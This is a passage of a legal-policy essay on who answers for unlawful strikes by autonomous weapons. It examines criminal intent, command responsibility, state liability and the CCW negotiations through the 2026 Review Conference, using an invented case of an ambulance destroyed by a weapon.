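Sparrow limits the argument by conceding that existing autonomous weapons are like other long-range weapons, and that an officer who fires artillery answers for the shells that land off target. A weapon that matches vehicles to a stored profile is much closer to the shell than to Sparrow's aircraft. Michael Robillard, in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, rejects the argument even for the aircraft, because he finds it incoherent that a machine could make a genuine decision yet bear no responsibility for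 it. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that someone senior enough could accept responsibility in advance, as a "blank check". That might settle who resigns, but it would be little use to a prosecutor, because courts convict people for what they did and knew.

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), again written with Harvard's clinic, turned the ethical argument into a legal one. It argued that an autonomous weapon could do things that would be war crimes if a person did them deliberately, while everyone involved, from operator to manufacturer, lacked the guilty mind that a conviction requires. It also argued that most civil suits would fail. *Mind the Gap* accepted that responsibility could fall on the state "relatively easily", so the gap it described concerns individuals and companies, and it proposed a ban as the remedy.

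### One ambulance, three commanders

People who speak of an accountability gap may mean that nobody was at fault, that somebody was at fault but committed no crime, or that somebody committed a crime that nobody can prove. An invented case helps to distinguish these meanings.

A commander releases a weapon to search a valley road for armoured vehicles. It destroys an ambulance that a local hospital has converted from an old troop carrier, killing the driver, a nurse and two wounded civilians. The software matched the ambulance's shape and engine heat to a target profile and took no account of the red crosses on the ambulance's sides.

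Suppose the commander was careful. In trials the weapon had let every marked ambulance pass, nobody had reported medical traffic on the road, and the strike resulted from a sensor fault that no feasible test would have revealed.

Or suppose the commander was reckless. The commander had read in the test report that the weapon mistakes one converted ambulance in twenty for a troop carrier, and knew that the hospital used the road, but released the weapon anyway because enemy armour might come through.

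A malicious commander would have known that the weapon would attack this ambulance, released it for that reason, and expected everyone to call the result a malfunction.

### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), lists war crimes in Article 8. They include intentionally directing attacks against civilians or against medical transports that properly display the red cross or red crescent. Article 30 requires intent and knowledge by default. A person intends a consequence if they want to cause it or are aware that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events". In 2014, in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, the court's appeals judges interpreted those words to mean virtual certainty.

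Under that standard, the malicious commander is guilty regardless of the weapon's autonomy, and the careful commander is innocent. The reckless commander would probably escape conviction in The Hague, because the one-in-twenty chance they foresaw is far from certainty. The same standard applies to an operator who activates the weapon on the commander's orders.

The chance also depends on how long the weapon runs. If a hundred such ambulances pass in a month and the errors are independent, which software errors may not be, the chance of destroying at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. A commander who left the weapon running all month would be nearly certain that it would kill an ambulance crew, without knowing which. No international court seems to have decided whether leaving it running amounts to intentionally directing an attack against any of the crews.

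In a 2021 article in the *Journal of International Criminal Justice*, Marta Bo, a scholar of international criminal law, examined the state of mind required for the crime of attacking civilians. People who misuse autonomous weapons will more often risk civilians' lives than aim at civilians, so the size of the accountability gap depends heavily on whether "intentionally" can cover conscious risk-taking. This is open to argument because Article 30 applies "unless otherwise provided".

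Elsewhere recklessness can be enough. Article 85 of Additional Protocol I makes it a war crime to attack civilians "wilfully". In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, trying General Stanislav Galić over the siege of Sarajevo, held that this word covers recklessness. Human Rights Watch wrote that a person could be directly liable under international criminal law only for deploying the weapon "intending to commit a crime". That fits the ICC's strict standard but is too narrow as a general account. National laws may also punish manslaughter or dereliction of duty, and a reckless commander is at greater risk from a court martial at home, if the government is willing to hold one.

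Governments often prosecute nobody for an unlawful strike, even when humans made every decision. In October 2015 the crew of an American gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. US investigators found that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict, but the military said this was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. Sixteen people faced administrative or disciplinary measures and none faced a criminal trial. The case supports sceptics who think autonomous weapons create no special accountability gap, since humans can already carry out an unlawful strike without it being treated as a crime. Michael Schmitt had made their legal case in his reply to *Losing Humanity*, arguing that the people who program and deploy a weapon remain accountable for it.

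The sceptics are right about the careful and reckless commanders, whose liability would be much the same with an ordinary missile. But Human Rights Watch identified a real difference. A court can convict a soldier who commits a crime even if no superior knew of it. If no soldier chose the target, the case depends on what people knew when they released the weapon, perhaps hours earlier.

### Command responsibility

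Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes military commanders liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent them or refer them for prosecution. This doctrine, known as command responsibility, might seem to fit a machine that acts like a subordinate.

Human Rights Watch found four obstacles to applying command responsibility to autonomous weapons. The decisive one is that a subordinate must have committed a crime, and a machine cannot commit one because it has no state of mind. The commander also may not know what the weapon is about to do, may be unable to stop it and cannot punish it.

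Proving what a commander knew is less of an obstacle than it looks. The lawyers relied on a standard under which commanders have no duty to enquire until they receive alarming information, and a "should have known" standard is easier to meet. They also wondered whether an error by one robot would put commanders on notice about others of the same model. It surely should if the robots run the same software, because they would share its defects, whereas one soldier's crime is poor evidence about the rest of the platoon. A commander who had heard about one robot's strike on an ambulance would find it hard to claim that a second such strike was unforeseeable.

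Even then, the wrong would be the commander's own decision to release the weapon. Gerald Mako, in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026), argues that command responsibility fails for autonomous weapons, but also that it can reach commanders who deploy systems with foreseeable, serious defects. Deploying such a system seems better treated as a matter of direct responsibility, which brings in the difficulties over recklessness. Command responsibility still applies one level up, for instance to a general who learns that officers are using the weapon to commit crimes and does nothing.

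### Developers and manufacturers

The engineers who trained the software may have finished years before the strike, in a country at peace. A war crime must be linked to an armed conflict, and their work may not have been at the time. Prosecutors could try to charge them as accomplices, but Article 25 of the Rome Statute requires an accomplice to help "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. The Yugoslavia tribunal required only that the accomplice know the help would assist a crime. Under either standard, someone else must have committed or attempted the crime, so if the reckless commander committed no crime under the Rome Statute, the ICC could not convict an engineer of assisting one.

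Suppose, though, that the manufacturer knew about the one-in-twenty error and left it out of the test report, so that the company was at fault and the commander had been careful. Human Rights Watch examined whether victims could sue in the United States, which it chose partly because its courts are unusually open to claimants. A contractor there is immune if the government approved precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor did not hide a known danger. A manufacturer that hid the error would lose this defence, but a separate immunity covers combat. This part of the gap has little to do with autonomy, since American courts used the combat immunity to protect the maker of the air-defence system aboard the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

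### The state

A state is responsible for conduct attributable to it that breaches one of its obligations. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces" and must pay compensation for violations "if the case demands".

A machine is not a person, so the act to attribute is the commander's release of the weapon. The state answers for that act even if the commander disobeyed orders. Mako therefore seems mistaken in considering attribution difficult when a weapon behaves unpredictably.

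A breach can be harder to show. The reckless commander probably failed to take feasible precautions, so the state is responsible whether or not a court convicts anyone. The careful commander took every feasible precaution, and lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake can still breach the rule of distinction. If it cannot, destroying the ambulance was an accident, and the state owes the families nothing under these rules.

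Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposed in her 2016 article *War Torts* that states be strictly liable for serious violations of IHL involving autonomous weapons. Victims would have a claim whichever commander released the weapon, and would not have to prove anyone's intent or recklessness. A government that chose an effective but unpredictable weapon would pay for the harm its errors caused. Space law has a similar rule: a state that launches an object pays for any damage it does on the ground, regardless of fault.

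Human Rights Watch had considered a no-fault scheme of this kind, modelled on compensation for vaccine injuries, and rejected it. It doubted that many governments would accept one, and argued that money paid without blame does not deter wrongdoing or recognise that victims have been wronged. This objection is good if compensation lets a reckless commander avoid punishment, but weaker if the commander was careful, because then there is nobody to punish and compensation is most of what the state can offer.

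The families would also need a court that could hear their claim. Foreign states are generally immune in national courts, and the International Court of Justice hears only disputes between states that have consented. Human Rights Watch recounts that American courts barred relatives of the airliner's passengers from suing the United States. Iran took the case to the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the United States settled, paying the families $61.8 million without accepting legal liability.

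### The principles and the states' proposals

The GGE had addressed responsibility in two of the guiding principles that the CCW's parties endorsed in 2019. Principle (b) requires states to retain human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and to consider this throughout a weapon's life cycle. Principle (d) calls for accountability in developing, deploying and using new weapons, including by operating them "within a responsible chain of human command and control".

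The two principles stop a government from blaming the machine, which Sparrow had also ruled out. But they do not identify who must answer for an unlawful strike or what state of mind would make that person guilty, so a prosecutor who cited both might still be unable to convict the reckless commander.

*Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023) gave the fullest answer from states that preferred to rely on existing law. Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom, and the United States submitted it, having proposed principles and good practices in 2022, and Poland later joined them as a sponsor. Article 6, on accountability, calls on states to deploy autonomous weapons only within a wider system for implementing IHL. That system would include training, a responsible chain of command, domestic law under which the state can hold its personnel to account, procedures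 for reporting possible violations, investigations, and action on the findings. Operators should also have controls they can readily understand and training in the weapon's limits.

Another article requires reliance on an autonomous function to be in good faith and consistent with due diligence, taking account of how well the function is expected to perform, what the alternatives are and how urgent the situation is. The careful commander would meet this standard, but the reckless one probably would not unless the need to stop the enemy's armour was very pressing.

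The six also proposed that states must not design weapons to carry out engagements "that would not be the responsibility of the commanders and operators". This clearly states where they wanted responsibility to lie, but hardly anyone would design a weapon for such engagements, and the accountability gap could arise unintentionally.

The draft's strength is its procedures. A working incident-reporting system would alert other commanders after the first ambulance was hit. Its weakness is that each state decides what its domestic law punishes, so a government that prosecuted only deliberate attacks could claim to have complied. The six states added that their articles created no new legal obligations.

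Other governments wanted new law. In 2021 an informal group of ten states, most of them Latin American, called for a new CCW protocol that would ban fully autonomous weapons and autonomous weapons that target people (Human Rights Watch, 2021). Argentina, Ecuador, Costa Rica and eight other states submitted *Draft Protocol VI* (2022) the following year. By 2023 its sponsors were nine Latin American states, Kazakhstan, Nigeria, Palestine, the Philippines and Sierra Leone, fourteen in all.

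Palestine and Pakistan also submitted their own proposals in 2023. According to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, Palestine, Pakistan and Austria all called for new rules prohibiting autonomous weapons that cannot be used with meaningful human control.

A ban would change the state's position more than the commander's. If the weapon in the valley were prohibited, releasing it would put the state in breach however careful the commander had been, so the families would not have to show that anyone had neglected a precaution. To convict a person, prosecutors would still need a law that made it a crime to use the weapon, and proof of the state of mind that law required.

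Russia, which opposed a new treaty, submitted a paper in 2022 on applying international law to autonomous weapons. In 2023 it described its armed forces' approach to weapons with AI. The CCW Group of Governmental Experts discussed responsibility and accountability separately in March 2023, but none of the papers it listed for 2022 or 2023 has responsibility in its title.

### Evidence after a strike

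In a 2022 SIPRI study, Bo, Laura Bruun and Vincent Boulanin observed that nobody disputed that humans must remain responsible, but the policy debate had paid little attention to how to hold them responsible in practice. They stressed traceability, the ability to connect what a weapon did to the people who developed and used it.

To convict the malicious commander, prosecutors would need to reconstruct the target profile, the software version, the limits set at release and what the sensors recorded. They would then have to show that the commander knew about the ambulance. Mako (2026) recommends logging and more interpretable software so that courts can judge whether the harm was foreseeable.

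Logs would be most useful for establishing what the machine did, such as whether a sensor failed or the weapon worked as its makers expected. They are much less useful for establishing what the commander believed, which prosecutors would have to infer from messages, briefings and the test reports the commander had opened. Some logs may also be lost, because a weapon that explodes on its target destroys any record it has not already transmitted, and an enemy may be jamming its transmissions.

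A record of human approval can also mislead. Mako cites reports that Israeli operators in Gaza spent an average of 20 seconds approving each target suggested by AI. A log would identify the approver but could not show whether they had checked the target. Sparrow raised a version of this problem in 2007, asking whether a pilot is responsible for a decision based on an AI's mistaken account of which aircraft are hostile.

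The state that carried out the strike would usually hold the records. Mako notes that courts may be unable to see a weapon's design or training data because that information is classified. The six states' draft articles call for internal reporting and investigation, but do not require a government to show the results to the victims or anyone else.

### What the GGE agreed in 2022 and 2023

The CCW's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) has one paragraph on responsibility. In it, the group recognised that every internationally wrongful act of a state, including one that may involve autonomous weapons, "entails international responsibility of that State". It added that states, and the humans responsible for planning and conducting attacks, must comply with IHL.

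This was existing law, but stating it by consensus made it harder for a government to disown a strike on the grounds that a machine had selected the target. The paragraph covers only wrongful acts, so it leaves open whether the careful commander's state owes anything. It also does not address when a person would be guilty of a crime.

In May 2023 the GGE came close to agreeing more. A draft of the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Report of the 2023 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2023) listed five ways for states to ensure accountability:

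- operating the weapons within a responsible chain of command
- designing them so that responsibility can be attributed to individuals and states
- training users in the weapons' capabilities and limits
- having laws and procedures for assessing individual responsibility
- reporting and investigating possible violations

The final text, the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Rapport du Groupe d'experts gouvernementaux sur les technologies émergentes* (2023), dropped the paragraph except for training, which it lists as one of several measures that states should take where necessary to comply with the law. It also replaced the draft's test for weapons reviews, "capable of being used in conformity" with the law, with the language of Principle (e).

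The talks ended in the early hours of 20 May. Article 36's *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles* reports that the meeting had excluded observer states, international organisations and campaign groups the previous day, at Russia's insistence. The states agreed that control over autonomous weapons "is needed to uphold compliance with international law", and the ICRC later cited that sentence in support of a treaty. They also recalled the guiding principles, so (b) and (d) still stood, but they left out the draft's provisions on tracing responsibility or investigating a strike.

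## One text for all three questions, 2024 to 2026

In November 2023, the CCW's parties asked the GGE to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The instrument could be a binding protocol or a political declaration, so governments that disagreed about a treaty could still work on the instrument's possible contents. The Chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, suggested a draft in 2024, which delegates called the rolling text, and kept revising it as states commented.

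By the end of 2025 the draft had separate parts on attacks, weapons reviews and accountability. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS (the UN's term for lethal autonomous weapon systems), dated 18 December, opens with a warning that no part has reached consensus until the whole text has. The Chair then turned the text into a draft report and circulated it on 7 July 2026, according to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026). The GGE adopted the final report during the night of Friday 4 September, after negotiations that the Permanent Representation of Italy to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) called intense.

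### Limits on attacks

The December text starts its rules on attack with prohibitions that hardly anyone disputes, such as the ban on inherently indiscriminate weapons. It then prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL" in the circumstances. The user must be able to both anticipate and limit the effects. A weapon that strikes every lorry it finds is predictable, but its user cannot limit the effects if it may drift out of the search area. Using a weapon confined to one field is also prohibited if nobody can tell what it will strike there.

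Because this ban depends on the circumstances, the weapon that wrongly flags 1% of civilian vehicles might be lawful on the closed supply route and unlawful near the town. But the words "as required by IHL" leave unresolved the dispute between the ICRC and the United States over what a commander must establish before activation, and each could accept the clause without changing its position. Panama defended the clause in the last week as an application of the existing rules on indiscriminate weapons and attacks, according to a machine-made transcript of the 2 September debate (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

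The December text also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists measures that states should take to ensure it:

- a human assesses the legal obligations
- users limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
- the weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters, including by learning in real time
- users can deactivate it in time, or it can disable or destroy itself
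- users keep it within a defined perimeter and restrict it to "military objects"

This list includes most of the precautions that would have saved the bus passengers. However, it contains no numbers, so a commander who chose a two-hour search has also limited its duration. The vagueness has a good reason, since two hours may be harmless over open sea but reckless beside a market. It also leaves each government to decide what suits the context.

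The parties negotiated these paragraphs in evening sessions during the last week. Türkiye then gave its interpretation on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript. It said the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. It added that a weapon may still act autonomously within parameters authorised beforehand by a human, for instance to navigate or protect itself.

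By July, the text no longer limited autonomous weapons to "military objects". The phrase was awkward because the treaty term is "military objectives", and the law already forbids attacks on anything else. The ICRC cites the phrase as a version of its own proposal to limit autonomous weapons to objectives that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. Read literally, the phrase would also have barred the weapons from targeting people.

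In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC asked states to restore the limit, because objects that are military by nature seldom become civilian before the weapon strikes. The limit would have protected the bus passengers without anyone having to watch the road. But it would have ruled out an autonomous strike on the bus while it was full of soldiers, and an army whose enemy moves in requisitioned vehicles would give up a lot by accepting it.

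The ICRC also proposed a ban on autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. The wording closely follows the treaty definition of an anti-personnel mine. The ICRC cited the danger to wounded and surrendering fighters. It also argued that police forces might adopt such weapons, although human rights law allows them to use lethal force only as a last resort, and that armed groups, criminals and terrorists might acquire them. The arguments about police and armed groups do not depend on whether a machine can recognise surrender, so Wood's replies on that point do not answer them. They also explain why the ICRC wanted to ban development as well as use, because a ban on use in war would not cover a police force that bought the same weapon.

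The Chair mentioned neither proposal when he listed the main changes in his revised draft on 3 September. The ICRC had in any case called the July draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a treaty in 2027, and treated its two proposed additions as things a treaty would need later.

### Reviews: "should", "must" and "material"

Under the December text, states "should" conduct weapons reviews, "in addition to their legal obligations", when they study, develop, acquire or adopt an autonomous weapon. Stop Killer Robots objected in March 2026 that Article 36 already makes reviews a legal duty. By September the Chair had changed "should" to "must" and added that states would act in accordance with their obligations under international law. In a joint statement, Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security welcomed "must" on the grounds that most states have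 a duty to conduct reviews.

The September wording uses a stronger verb but may require less of some governments. The December wording recommended reviews to every state, in addition to its existing legal duties. The September wording requires a review only from states already legally obliged to conduct one. Parties to Additional Protocol I therefore have the same duty as before. The United States and Türkiye, which are not parties, may have to conduct only the narrower check implied by the Geneva Conventions.

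Ukraine wanted the text to link reviews less closely to the protocol. It pointed out that some states outside the protocol have effective review procedures while some parties have none. It described reviews as "an emerging standard of international law" and hoped the text would help the standard develop. The United Kingdom was content to keep the first sentence close to the GGE's guiding Principle (e), because it saw more value in the second, which encourages states to exchange practices voluntarily.

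Türkiye's statement of 4 September works against Ukraine's hope. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that "must" reflects existing obligations and applies to each state only to the extent of its own obligations. It also said that accepting the word did not mean acknowledging settled customary law. Its agreement is therefore hard to cite as evidence that reviews are a customary duty.

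States also argued over which software updates should require another review. The December text covered modifications with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. Stop Killer Robots wanted to delete "significant" as too permissive. By September the word was "substantial", which Belgium and Mexico disliked. The United Kingdom and Mozambique proposed "material", which the United Kingdom said was more familiar to people who conduct reviews. The Chair adopted "material" on 3 September, saying that terms such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous, according to that day's United Nations transcript.

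Whichever adjective is used, this clause suits autonomous weapons better than the Dutch test of "the effect on the target" because it names the targeting functions. The retraining that tripled the software's false alarms would plainly count under it, but only if someone tested the update and found the increase.

It is also unclear which equipment the text covers. The adopted report's characterisation covers any set of weapons and technical parts "operating together" that is "capable of" finding, choosing and attacking a target, with lethal results, without a human operator intervening. In the December version, the combination had to be "functionally integrated". Aurel Sari, an international lawyer, argues in EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that the change matters. A weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it,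 so the two are not functionally integrated. In a network of sensors and launchers, different parts may find, confirm and strike a target on different days. If equipment only has to be capable of contributing, it may need a review under Article 36 even when it is not itself a weapon. Sari doubts whether states intended this. The Chair had told them the new phrase means the same as the old one.

The Chair made clear that a weapon still counts as autonomous if people choose only a class of targets and the system decides which objects within that class to engage. The weapon sent to look for a certain model of bus is therefore covered.

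The testing provisions also changed during the last week. The December text called for "realistic simulations" of operational use, and the July draft called for tests in realistic and variable environments. When the Chair dropped those adjectives, Australia, Mexico and Ukraine asked him to keep "realistic". Utrecht University and the institute warned that without "variable" a state could test a weapon in too narrow a range of settings, and they suggested "representative and anticipated" environments.

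The December text required states to ensure that certain people understood a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects. On 3 September, the Chair decided that nobody can guarantee understanding, and changed the requirement so that the capabilities, limitations and effects "can be understood". That is realistic, but a weapon can meet the new standard even if the commander does not understand it.

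### Accountability and the argument over "traceable"

The December text restored most of the accountability measures that the GGE had dropped from its 2023 report. States, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible for their decisions, because responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". States must ensure individual accountability, including by operating the weapons within a responsible chain of human command and control. They must also prevent and suppress violations, and have "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate, report and act on incidents that may involve violations.

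Under that last clause, the state whose weapon destroyed the ambulance would have to investigate whether the commander was careful, reckless or malicious. But the clauses would not change the outcome of a trial. States ensure accountability "in accordance with their obligations under IHL", so whether the reckless commander is guilty still depends on which court hears the case. The text also doesn't provide for compensation. A lawyer for IHLYI, an observer group, urged states to let victims bring civil claims and to consider the individuals in private companies who design, program and test the weapons.

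In September, states disagreed over how far a government's investigations are an internal matter. Ukraine said the duties to suppress and investigate violations are customary law and not purely an internal matter. Peru was willing to delete the word "internal". Mozambique wanted each state to choose its own methods. The Chair's revised draft of 3 September reduced the paragraph to what he considered its essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters".

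The December text had not used the words predictable, reliable, traceable or explainable. They were in the July draft, and Mexico, Peru and Spain argued for keeping traceability in September. The United Kingdom objected that engineers usually call a system "traceable" when its development, its data and the logic behind its outputs can be reconstructed, not when a weapon can be traced back to an accountable decision-maker. The British delegate did not insist on removing the idea but thought "explainability" covered it. The British were right about the usage, and the confusion mattered because a state could have complied with a duty of traceability by keeping excellent records of its training data, without recording who released the weapon.

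Utrecht University and the institute proposed writing the substance into the text instead of the label. They argued that the ban on effects that nobody can anticipate already implied predictability, and that testing covered reliability. Traceability was the least represented of the three, so they suggested adding to the paragraph on investigations that states should keep records, such as operational logs, sufficient to "recount and review" how the weapon functioned.

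The proposal would have made it harder for a malicious commander to pass off the strike on the ambulance as a malfunction. But it used only the word "should", left the records with the state that carried out the strike, and did not mention what the commander had known. When the Chair summarized his changes the next morning, he did not mention logs. He kept the disputed terms, which many delegations valued, and added an explanation of what they require.

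### The last two days

The biggest deletion the Chair announced on 3 September concerned making and selling the weapons. Under the December version, states "shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with IHL, except for a few for training and developing countermeasures. Ukraine had asked whether this was meant to match the absolute bans in treaties on weapons of mass destruction. Australia could accept the paragraph but expected future negotiators to work out the exceptions.

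The Chair said that some delegations would not accept "shall", because it is treaty language, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already have. He removed the paragraph and left the matter to possible future negotiations. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted this, and Armenia had wanted the text to address transfers and the risk of diversion. The loss is considerable for countries that import weapons, because they depend on sellers for much of their evidence and the paragraph would have given sellers a rule against supplying a weapon that nobody could use lawfully.

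The revised draft still attracted wide support. Switzerland, Brazil and Canada each called it a "landing zone" or something close to it, and France reminded delegates that the draft was not a treaty. The United States said its main remaining concern was whether the text stated the law accurately for countries with different treaty obligations. Russia welcomed the draft as a step towards consensus but wanted more changes. On Friday evening the Chair proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline, and the parties went back into a closed room to finish.

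Four days later, states discussed the result at a preparatory meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria regretted that a few delegations had demanded last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that the text had lost important paragraphs. But it called the elements a solid basis and said another mandate merely to discuss them would solve nothing. Russia also welcomed the report, but it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions or prohibitions and held that each state should decide how to exercise human control. Türkiye had said before the adoption that the GGE's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument or the basis for one.

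The report accommodated these views by leaving the next decision to the Review Conference in November. It recommended that the conference endorse the set of elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions" and decide by consensus how the GGE's work should continue.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

Support for negotiations had grown quickly. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiating. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70, including 66 of the CCW's 128 parties, just over half. Halfway through the Review Conference, the campaign counted 98 states in favour of a treaty, though they did not necessarily endorse this text as its basis (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

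The conference was due to run from 16 to 20 November. On the Monday, Russia held up the agenda in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. An all-night session ended just before five on Saturday morning without overcoming Russia's objections, according to *Guardian* reporting cited in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

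In the final dispute, Russia would not accept the verb "negotiate", so states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). As the title suggests, Løvold also holds the United States partly responsible. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express, describes both countries as reluctant to accept a binding agreement.

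The new wording goes further than the old mandate in one respect, because states are now to produce an instrument, not just elements of one. But Løvold says that instrument has "no clear content". The September text is the obvious place to start, and the ICRC and Austria will presumably try to restore what was removed from it. Delegations can also reopen the parts they disliked. Endorsing the elements could not have prevented this, because the GGE had asked for an endorsement that would not restrict later discussions.

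The work will continue until 2028. The GGE is to recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The recommendation also needs consensus, so any party can block one in favour of a treaty, as Russia blocked the word "negotiate".
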